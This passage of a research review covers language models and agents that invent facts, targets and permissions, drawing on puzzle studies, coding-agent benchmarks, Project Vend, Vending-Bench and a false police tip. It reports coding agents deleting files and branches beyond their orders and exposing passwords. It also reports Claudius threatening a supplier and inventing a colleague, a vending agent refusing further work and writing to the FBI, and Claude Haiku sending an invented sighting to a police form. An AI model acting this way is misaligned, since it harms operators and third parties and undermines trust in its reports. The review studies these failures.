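On some puzzles, models lean towards answering "possible" instead. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (February 2026), by Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, tested models on lists of either-or statements, such as "either A is on the Blue team or B is on the Red team". In some lists, the statements could not all be true together. The open models more often mistook impossible lists for possible ones than the reverse. Qwen3-Next, the most accurate on the longest lists, recognised every contradictory list of five statements, but only 76.7% of those with 100. The researchers did not count invented statements, but this error could result from losing track of a real statement, not from inventing one.

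### Puzzles with a missing price

*TREECUT* (Ouyang, July 2025) tested what models do when a puzzle really is missing information, using puzzles about food prices. In one example, a burger costs 14 dollars, three scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers, and a sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three eggs. An egg therefore costs 8 dollars and the sandwich 11. Without the sentence about the eggs and burgers, nobody can work out the price of the sandwich.

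Ouyang generated 500 such unanswerable puzzles for each setting and told the models to answer "unknown" if the information was insufficient. GPT-4o made up a price in 12.0% of the puzzles where the full chain had two steps and 64.0% where it had eight. o3-mini did so most often on the shortest chains, at 44.0%, and between 19.2% and 25.6% of the time on longer ones. o3-mini solved all the answerable versions, so it could do the arithmetic.

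Ouyang read 20 of o3-mini's wrong answers to the shortest puzzles and found the same invented rule in all of them, that a dish costs the same at every restaurant. In one, o3-mini described this as "a common (though unstated) assumption in these puzzles". It used the rule to assume that a pizza had the same price at two restaurants, and then concluded that a lasagna cost 11 dollars at the second. That result contradicted the rule, because the puzzle gave the lasagna's price at the first restaurant as 6 dollars.

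When the prompt also included three solved and three unanswerable examples, o3-mini's rate fell to between 2.4% and 3.6%. The other models improved little or got worse. So o3-mini could detect the gap, and the examples changed how it responded. GPT-4o's errors look different. In the two that Ouyang describes, it misread the puzzle, confusing a dish's price at one restaurant with its price at another.

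### Why a model adds rules to a complete puzzle

An invented edge spoils an answer only if the model writes the edge and then treats it as part of the puzzle. Most of the proposed explanations address one of these steps.

Habits from training may explain the first. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (May 2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues altered well-known puzzles and competition problems. In a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits, they made the rabbits "permanently infertile". A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and solved the original puzzle instead. On 50 altered maths problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 47.6% of the time, against 56.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model on which it was built. These figures count only attempts in which the model had recognised the altered condition. The margins of error overlap, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

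*The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026) provides stronger evidence, from newer models. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues took 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the riddle has no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions right. The 100 people who took the same test got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. The better a model could recite a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The models ran without extended reasoning, which might have improved their scores.

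These cases involve famous texts, but a random graph has no famous version. The experiment that comes closest to showing an invented edge is in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (April 2026). Dai, Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on parts of a single ten-point graph. Each prompt showed one part and asked for a route within it. Early in training, the models used connections that existed in the whole graph but not in the part they were shown. Models trained on very little data never stopped doing this. The experiment shows that learned connections can override a complete prompt, though it tested only small models that had learned one particular graph.

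Heyman and Zylberberg's puzzles were not part of a larger graph that a model could have memorised. The two researchers suggest instead that models represent numbers or order poorly, which makes items late in a sequence easier to confuse. The edges in their sample prompts are sorted, so (6,7) comes last whenever a graph contains it. A simpler explanation may be that models have learned to expect lists to end with that edge. Shuffling the edges would test this.

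Training can also encourage invention by rewarding only definite answers. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) scored models on 274 problems that lacked a necessary fact. Models scored higher if they asked for the fact, gave an answer conditional on it or declined to answer, and lower if they made one up. After further training that rewarded correct answers to complete problems, Qwen3-8B's score on these problems fell from 22.81 to 8.66, while its score on ordinary school maths problems rose from 83.69 to 93.85. This fits o3-mini's behaviour on the restaurant puzzles well but does not explain the colouring errors, where the invention led to the answer "impossible".

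Heyman and Zylberberg's main explanation concerns the second step, in which the model treats the edge as a stated rule. They suggest that models do not reliably separate the prompt from their own reasoning, so a model may later take an edge it wrote in passing as given. The prompts were short enough to stay in the models' context throughout, so the models had not lost the original list. The researchers propose marking the prompt and the reasoning differently inside the model, but they did not test this, and their results show that the error occurs without establishing that this is the cause.

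Later work gives the idea some indirect support. In October 2026, Madiraju reported in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* that small open models sometimes attributed a fact to a passage when only the question contained it. But these models were confusing two parts of the prompt, and Madiraju does not say how often this happened.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (November 2026) studies a task closer to a planner's work. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues asked three reasoning models to turn fully stated scheduling and logic problems into programs, and to leave the solving to the programs. In 88 of the 1,791 programs that ran, the model had written some of its own decisions into the program as fixed values. Some of these values were harmless or even necessary. But when the model's reasoning had reached a wrong answer, only one of 13 programs with such values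 gave a right one, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that worked everything out afresh.

The researchers also tried two warnings against solving the problem in advance. Before the warnings, 40 of the programs that GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, wrote to plan a day of meetings printed an answer from the model's reasoning. Under one warning no programs did this, and under the other a single program did. Other programs calculated a schedule but visited the friends in an order the model had already chosen. Their number rose from 11 to 15 under one warning and fell to 7 under the other.

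## Coding agents that guess the target and scope of an order

When a model calls a solvable puzzle impossible, the only result is a wrong answer, but a coding agent acts on its mistakes. A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer. The model proposes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes another until it considers the job done. People now give coding agents maintenance work on software that others depend on, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, and their orders often don't say which file or which service.

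*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do with such orders. Its test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. The team modelled each family on a documented accident, a known security flaw or the documentation of a real tool.

### Thirty-two versions of each order

Each family has a fixed set-up, one correct action and 32 versions of the order. The versions differ in three ways:

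- **Clarity of intent (four levels).** The clearest orders state the action in full. The vaguer ones drop the context and hint that the system is in live use, so the agent has to judge whether the operator wants it to act now.
- **Certainty of target (four levels).** The clearest orders give the target's full, unique name. The vaguest use phrases like "the old one" that fit several things.
- **Possible damage (two levels).** The order places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

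Each family has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, which makes 2,208 orders in all. The team wrote the clearest version of each order by hand and made the others by swapping phrases. Only the wording changes, so any systematic difference in behaviour comes from it.

The researchers tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode, which works with models from different companies. The agents ran on isolated computers with confirmation turned off, so no person approved their commands.

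### From "the old one" to a deleted branch

One family is about deleting stale branches. A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and it goes stale when people stop using it. Suppose a project has three branches. Maria finished with "login-test" last year, Tom abandoned "login-test-2" but may want it back, and the whole team builds on "release". The clearest order might be "Delete Maria's finished branch, login-test", while a vague one might be "Get rid of the old one". The names and wording here are made up, but the steps follow the paper's design.

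After receiving the vague order, the agent lists the branches and their dates, and two look old. It can ask which one the operator means. If it picks Tom's branch instead, it puts that name into a delete command. Git, the program that manages the branches, normally won't delete work that nobody has merged into the main code, so the agent may add an option that forces the deletion. Tom's work is then gone, and the agent reports that it has removed the old branch.

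A program then compares the project before and after the run, using rules that the researchers wrote for the task. If only Maria's branch is gone, the run is a safe success. If the agent deleted Tom's, it acted on a wrong target. If it deleted both, or used the force option unnecessarily, it exceeded the scope of the order. A run can make both errors. A test that only checked whether the agent had deleted an old branch might pass all of these runs.

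If the program finds no relevant action, a language model classifies the agent's last message as a question, a refusal or a deferral. In a deferral, the agent only analyses the problem, writes a plan or reports a dry run. A person who labelled 100 of these messages agreed with the model on 85 and found seven unclear.

### What agents did with vague orders

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. The paper's abstract presents this range as a share of all runs, but the range for all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%.

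The table compares the clearest and vaguest orders, in per cent. The last three columns count only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Order | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 31.4 |
| Target at its vaguest | 59.5 | 8.6 | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Intent stated in full | 72.3 | 50.9 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Intent at its vaguest | 58.5 | 29.4 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
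| Contained system | 65.5 | 42.4 | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| Shared or live system | 64.0 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 54.3 |

A missing target did the most harm, and the amount of damage an error could do made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that agents don't become more careful when an error would do more damage. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing at both levels of possible damage.

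The five combinations of agent and model differed greatly in how often they asked. These figures are percentages of all runs:

| Agent and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
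| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most violations, because it nearly always acted. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and the researchers suggest that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a built-in action. Yet violations were about equally common in both, so an agent that asks often may still not ask when it is about to do damage. The extra questions mostly replaced dry runs and correct actions.

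Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but the pattern was less regular as the intent became vaguer. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs with the clearest intent, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness and 49.6% with the vaguest intent. Ji and colleagues think that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask ("Which branch?"), whereas a vague intent does not.

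Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are the smaller models in their families, and their makers have since released stronger models, so the rates may be out of date.

### Guessed targets, assumed permissions and careless commands

UnderSpecBench allows only a rough estimate of how often agents invent targets, because it does not separate inventions from misreadings. When the order named the target exactly, agents acted on something else in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. Those errors are misreadings or carelessness, since the order left no gap to fill. With the vaguest targets the figure was 75.1%, and most of the increase must come from invented targets. For example, "the old one" fits several branches, and nothing in the order or the scene supports the agent's choice among them.

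A few of these choices may have been reasonable. In the researchers' logs, agents inferred a plausible target from what they found around them, and if the dates had singled out one branch, picking it would have been justified. The test accepts only one action per task, so it may mark some defensible choices as wrong.

Excess scope is harder to classify. Agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of runs even when the order named the target exactly, so a missing target can't be the explanation, though some of these orders were vague about intent. An agent that adds the force option out of habit has been careless, but one that adds it to get past a safeguard nobody told it to override has invented a permission. Both may run the same command, so comparing the system before and after cannot distinguish them.

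Carelessness probably explains much of the overreach on live systems. Agents exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, against 14.4% to 37.6% in the other seven groups. Many services in the first two groups share the same settings, so an agent could correctly identify the alert it has to silence but unintentionally affect others by editing a rule that covers them too.

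*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines permissions. In one scenario, the operator casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project ("README.md" and "notes.txt"), and the last, ".env.old", is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. Three of the four agents that the researchers compared deleted the passwords.

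The password file is a borderline case. Its name ends in "old" and the order was to tidy up, so the agent had some reason to treat it as rubbish, though opening it would have shown that it wasn't. The agent had no such reason to delete the project's own notes. It assumed permission to empty the folder, though neither the order nor the scene gave it.

The researchers also ran the same scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the operator had authorised. Claude Code never overstepped with the paragraph, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. Every model they tried in more than one agent showed a rise of between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points. So agents respect limits they can read, and when the limits are missing they sometimes assume generous ones. But the operator has to think of the limits beforehand, which short orders avoid.

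The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, against 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which agent it ran in. In UnderSpecBench, Codex had asked more questions than OpenCode but committed no fewer violations. The difference may be that OpenHands stops to ask as part of its routine, while Codex lets the model decide when to ask.

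*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, across four agents and five models. In its main example, the order was only to move a database to a new format, but all four agent–model pairs exposed the live system's passwords. The test generates scenarios to draw out this behaviour, so the 19.51% rate is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary work.

### Taking details out of complete orders

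UnderSpecBench starts with tasks that the researchers wrote. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, began with existing tests for agents, in which the orders were complete, and removed details. Their team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, sorts the details into four kinds:

| Kind of detail | Order that lacks it | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | For whom, and how long |
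| Constraint | "List top customers." | Top by revenue or by number of orders |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which one, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and by what means |

A language model picks out the details in an order and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality and guessability. Criticality is how badly the task fails if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. A detail's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). In a payroll task, for example, the name of the attendance file has a criticality of 1, but its guessability is 0.5 because an agent could find it by listing the folder, so its priority is 0.5.

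The model then deletes the detail or replaces it with something vaguer. An order to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with the exact colour code, becomes an order to change their colour, to use "a specific shade of blue" or to use "an appropriate color". With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, at least one of three attempts succeeded on 29.6% of tasks after deletions, but on only 19.2% after vague replacements. Pu and colleagues think that an expression like "the file" encourages a confident wrong guess, while a missing detail may be easier to notice.

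Finally, agents attempt each altered task several times, and the results determine its class. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the end states differ, and benign if all attempts reach the same successful result. The researchers discard tasks that the removal has turned into a different but complete order, such as "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" shortened to "Find me all users". The published set has 285 altered tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

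The researchers tested the models on the set with and without a tool for asking questions. Another language model played the operator and answered only questions about the removed details. The figures are the percentage of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged over the models.

| Source of the tasks | Complete order | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed |
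|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 91 | 73 | 79 |

The office figures come from only 13 original tasks. On the tool tasks, questions helped most when the missing detail was outcome-critical. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of these tasks when given complete orders. When the detail was missing, it solved 14% without asking questions and 70% with questions. Without questions, it solved between 37% and 42% of tasks that lacked a goal, constraint or input, but 92% of the few that lacked context, evidently because it could work out most of the context itself.

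When repairing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the question tool in only 11% of attempts, Gemini 3 Pro in 12% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 used it in 81%, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its 88% on the original tasks. But when the researchers reviewed attempts that included questions, they found that GPT-5.2 had asked too many in 38% of its attempts, the highest share of any model.

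The description of the operator also affected how often the model asked questions. Across 300 attempts at the tool tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions said the operator was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive and told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Asking improved progress on the tasks by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

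LHAW's classes show whether agents recovered the original detail, but not whether they had grounds for what they wrote. In one payroll task, the researchers deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The order still named the attendance data and the salary rates, and asked for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". An agent that multiplied hours by pay would be making a warranted inference, yet LHAW treats a question about which calculation to perform as the expected response. An agent can't work out a missing colour code by reasoning, so if it needs one, it must either ask or invent it.

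### When a lucky guess scores as well as a question

Most tests of coding agents check only the final result. An agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked, even though its guess had no more support than a wrong one. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, argue that such tests reward confident guessing and hide the problem until people start using the agents. UnderSpecBench partly shares this flaw. An agent can earn a safe success by picking the right branch by luck but not by asking, though Ji and colleagues plan to give credit for questions. LHAW reduces the effect of luck by using repeated attempts to sort gaps in instructions, but it then counts a task as solved if one attempt in three succeeds.

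HiL-Bench deals with luck in two ways. First, its 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software repairs, have gaps that an agent has almost no chance of guessing. An unstated number of retries doesn't qualify, because an experienced programmer would try three. Each task has three to five gaps, 1,131 in total, where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The team kept a task only if agents that could not ask solved it at most 5% of the time. Second, HiL-Bench scores the questions themselves:

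precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = gaps resolved by a question ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks about everything scores poorly on Ask-F1. If it asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts, both when it had all the information and when it had a question tool instead. It also shows the percentage of gaps that the agent asked about.

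| Model | Queries: full information | Queries: must ask | Queries: gaps asked about | Repairs: full information | Repairs: must ask | Repairs: gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |

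The success rates are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap, so missing one out of four is enough to fail. They are a poor guide to everyday orders, where an agent can fill many of the gaps sensibly. The share of gaps that agents asked about is more informative, and on software repairs it never reached 40%. The researchers suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fall back on common patterns, even when the project needs something else.

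Many of these gaps appear only once the work is under way. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database orders when it had access to the databases, and 11% when it did not. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

In another version of the same paper, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. In one failure, GPT-5.4 had information that the database had no column for economic resilience, but it matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column anyway and ran its query. The researchers call this fabrication and distinguish it from a misunderstanding. In another, GPT-5.4 misread an order to find mentorship badges, dropping the word "mentorship" and searching for any badge.

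The researchers attributed only ten of the 192 database failures in which the agent pursued a wrong goal or made something up to fabrication. But they classed most reasoning failures as wrong beliefs, and many of those would probably count as inventions under a broader definition. For example, one order asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. An agent that settles on 25 seconds has invented a constraint, though not knowingly.

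Claude more often noticed a problem and carried on. In nine of its 20 failures of this kind on database tasks without the question tool, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Noticing the gap is evidently not enough if the agent still assumes it must answer.

Both skills seem to be trainable. HiL-Bench gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, a reward for each question that addressed a real gap and a small penalty for each that did not. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software repairs, and vice versa. *Ask or Assume* has one agent look for missing information while another writes the code, without changing the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.40% of a set of underspecified software repairs, significantly more than a single agent.

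## Agents that acted on facts they had made up

An agent that works for hours or weeks has to keep track of what has already happened, such as whether a delivery came or a command took effect, and it can invent these facts too. The evidence for this is thinner than for household plans or puzzles, and comes mainly from three incidents described by the people who ran the systems or found the error in their logs. These incidents help to explain how an invented fact leads to an action, but not how often that happens.

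### The drone that never flew north

In *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems* (2025), Crase, Pywell and Rosser of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, a government research agency, tested whether a language model could fly a drone by writing the control program itself. Most earlier projects had put simplified software between the model and the aircraft. Early models needed this software because their programs often called packages and functions that did not exist.

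The researchers worked in a simulator for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and let the model run its own code through a program called Open Interpreter. Their main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they also tried open models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Google. The models were able to install the simulator and the packages they needed. A typical order was to launch a four-rotor drone, climb to 20 metres, "fly 100m north, and then return to land". Harder orders were to fly a circle of 100-metre radius, or to fly a kilometre towards Sydney, which meant working out where Sydney is.

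The model divided each flight into stages and wrote code to connect to the aircraft, start it, take off, fly to points it had calculated, and come back. This generally worked, but not reliably at the first attempt. In one failure, the simulated aircraft took off and kept climbing, while the model proceeded as if the aircraft had flown north and completed every stage.

The order left out nothing important, and the model seems to have interpreted it correctly, but it made up the aircraft's position. Crase and colleagues don't explain the error, but a similar one could arise if a program didn't check whether the aircraft had carried out a command. The program might send the command to fly north, wait 30 seconds and print "Reached northern point" without ever reading the aircraft's position. The model would then treat that line as a report from the aircraft, although the model itself had written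 it before take-off.

Once the models observed a failure, or the user told them about it, they quickly rewrote their code and often succeeded on a later attempt. They could usually fix the flying once the false fact was corrected. The error did no damage because the aircraft was simulated, and the researchers recommend trying each new order in simulation before sending it to a real drone.

### A colleague called Sarah

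The drone's error lasted for one flight, but a model that runs a business can make things up and rely on them for weeks. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The staff called the agent Claudius, according to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the experiment.

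Claudius's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to keep its balance above zero. They included the shop's addresses and an email address for Andon Labs, whose employees would restock the shop for an hourly fee. Claudius could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The shop's full history was too long for the model to take in at once, so Claudius also kept notes to consult later. Some of the information it had was deliberately false. For instance, its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs was secretly playing the wholesaler.

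Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up. Customers needed an account name to pay, so the model had a detail to fill in, much like a planner that writes a time limit because the form has a space for one.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No gap in its instructions had required it to invent her, and no one of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the night it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs in person. In the morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees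 objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to the company's security staff.

The claims were oddly consistent with each other, since someone who had signed a contract in person would have a body and could deliver drinks. Claudius's instructions described it as "a digital agent", so it had the correct fact throughout. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, though it mentions that Claudius had discovered some of the deceptions in its set-up, such as that its messages were going through Slack and not email.

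The episode ended after Claudius noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled staff and went back to running the shop. The false memory happened to restore normal behaviour, but Claudius used its notes to find out what had happened earlier, and a record of an imaginary meeting looks the same there as a record of a real one.

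Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius had a system for recording customers, suppliers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. In the first phase, it had given customers a low price and an optimistic date without checking. With the checks, its prices were higher and its delivery times longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

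Anthropic mentions no new imaginary colleagues in this phase. But it chose which incidents to report, so there may have been others, and it had changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so nobody can tell which change helped. Claudius also still accepted false facts from customers. The shop now had a second agent as its chief executive, and the staff were voting on a name for it. One employee falsely said that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After a suggestion to change the name to "Big Mihir", in honour of an employee called Mihir, Claudius falsely announced that Mihir had been elected as the real chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to intervene.

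### An order that had not arrived

Andon Labs had earlier built a simulated version of such a business, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), and readers can follow one wrong fact step by step in its records. An agent runs a vending machine with $500 in starting money and a daily fee of $2. It orders goods by email from simulated suppliers, and a second agent stocks the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

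Models of very different ability failed in the same way. The supplier confirms an order and gives an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent treats the goods as delivered and tells the second agent to stock them, where a person would wait or check again in the afternoon. The goods may not arrive until later that day, when another email announces them, and until then the stocking fails.

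This first error is closer to a misreading than Sarah was, because the supplier really had given that date and the agent only ignored the word "expected". The inventions came afterwards. This is how the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed over about 18 simulated days:

| What happened | What the agent concluded | A simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stocking failed | The system had broken down | The goods were still on their way |
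| Days passed without sales | The business would fail after ten such days | Only ten days of unpaid fees end a run, and the agent had money |
| The $2 fee continued after the agent announced that the business had closed | Criminals were taking the money | An email about a closure doesn't close anything |
| Automatic messages told the agent to continue | The business was dead and now a matter for the police | The run was still going |

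The agent looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and addressed a report of financial crime to the FBI. It then refused to do any more work. By its own count, it had $476 of the original $500 left.

Each conclusion makes some sense if the one before it is true. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that goods arrive late on 30% of the mornings they are expected and the stocking software breaks down 1% of the time. Late goods would then explain about 98% of stocking failures. An agent that treats the delivery as certain has ruled out that explanation, so every failed attempt seems to confirm that the software is broken. If the agent had recorded the delivery as an assumption, as an army staff would, the first failure would have been a good reason to drop that assumption.

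Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and in one demand asked for $30,926.50. A run by OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same delivery error and got stuck in a way similar to the drone. The model repeatedly wrote that it would move on to the next day but never called the tool that does this. It made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages.

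Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and stopped doing anything useful. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox for most of that time. It noticed that the supplier had sent the email after the failed attempt to stock the machine, so it tried again and began to sell things.

Backlund and Petersson found little connection between when these breakdowns began and when the model's limited memory filled up. Even the model with the highest average result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote to the FBI in its worst run. It averaged $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and each had only five runs. Andon Labs has since released harder versions. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, describes two of them, one that lasts a simulated year and another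 in which several agents compete.

### The tip about a murder

In the third incident, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Claudius's customers could see that something was wrong, but nobody noticed this incident for more than two months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have.

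Claude's task, in Anthropic's words, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". This order was very open, since Claude had to think up the tasks as well as do them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article on the report, quotes its account of the rules, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive. The rules did not forbid Claude to fill in and send a form.

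One of the random pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", in the area around a street that the page named. Anthropic points out that the website gave no description of the perpetrator. The model had invented both the description and the sighting.

The wording of the tip doesn't show what the model took to be true. It may have treated itself as a witness, as Claudius had treated itself as a man in a blazer. Or it may have treated the form as an exercise and filled it with sample text, in which case it held no false memory and its mistake was to send the text to a real police force. The limits on the task don't settle this either. A false tip could reasonably count as destructive, but the model may have seen only a form that nobody had told it to avoid. Fortune's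 *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic describes most of the cases in its report as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The tip looks like an exception, because no rule specifically barred forms.

The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and told the police in the week it published its report, on 9 October. The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

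In the shop and vending machine cases, the agent that invented a fact also acted on it, but here acting on it was left to other people. Without the spam filter, a detective might have spent time on a sighting that never happened, with no access to the logs that would have explained it.

### False memories and false limits

These errors spread in a way that the invented restrictions in the colouring puzzles could not. An invented edge only removed options, as did the ten-minute limit in the example of the two drones at the gate. An agent that obeys such a limit may do less than it should, but the limit gives it no reason to do anything the operator has forbidden.

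A false fact about the past can also remove options. An agent that treats its business as closed stops selling. But a false fact can give an agent reasons to act, too. An agent reports a theft to the FBI only if it thinks a theft has taken place, and Claudius had no reason to threaten to replace Andon Labs until someone there denied that Sarah existed. Further facts can follow from the first, whereas an invented edge in a graph-colouring puzzle leads only to conclusions about colours.

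An agent is also more likely to run into evidence against an invented fact than against an invented constraint. The stock is missing, or an employee says that there is no Sarah, whereas a ten-minute limit that nobody set can last a whole mission without being contradicted. Contradicting evidence gives the agent a chance to correct itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually did so, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained each contradiction with another invention and moved further from the truth.

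The contrast is less clear in a running business than in a puzzle. The Sonnet agent also worked from a false rule that ten days without sales would end the business. This was stricter than the real rule, and in a puzzle it would only have ruled out some options. In the vending machine business it acted as a deadline, and as the deadline approached, the agent sent its notices to the executives and announced that it was closing.

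## Spacecraft commands whose unstated parts are left blank

The vending and coding agents decided for themselves whatever their orders left open. OrbitTAMP, a spacecraft planner that Stanford University researchers described in October 2026, instead has its language model write down only what the operator's command supports and mark everything else as unspecified. Orbit-calculation software, which doesn't generate text, then fills in the rest.

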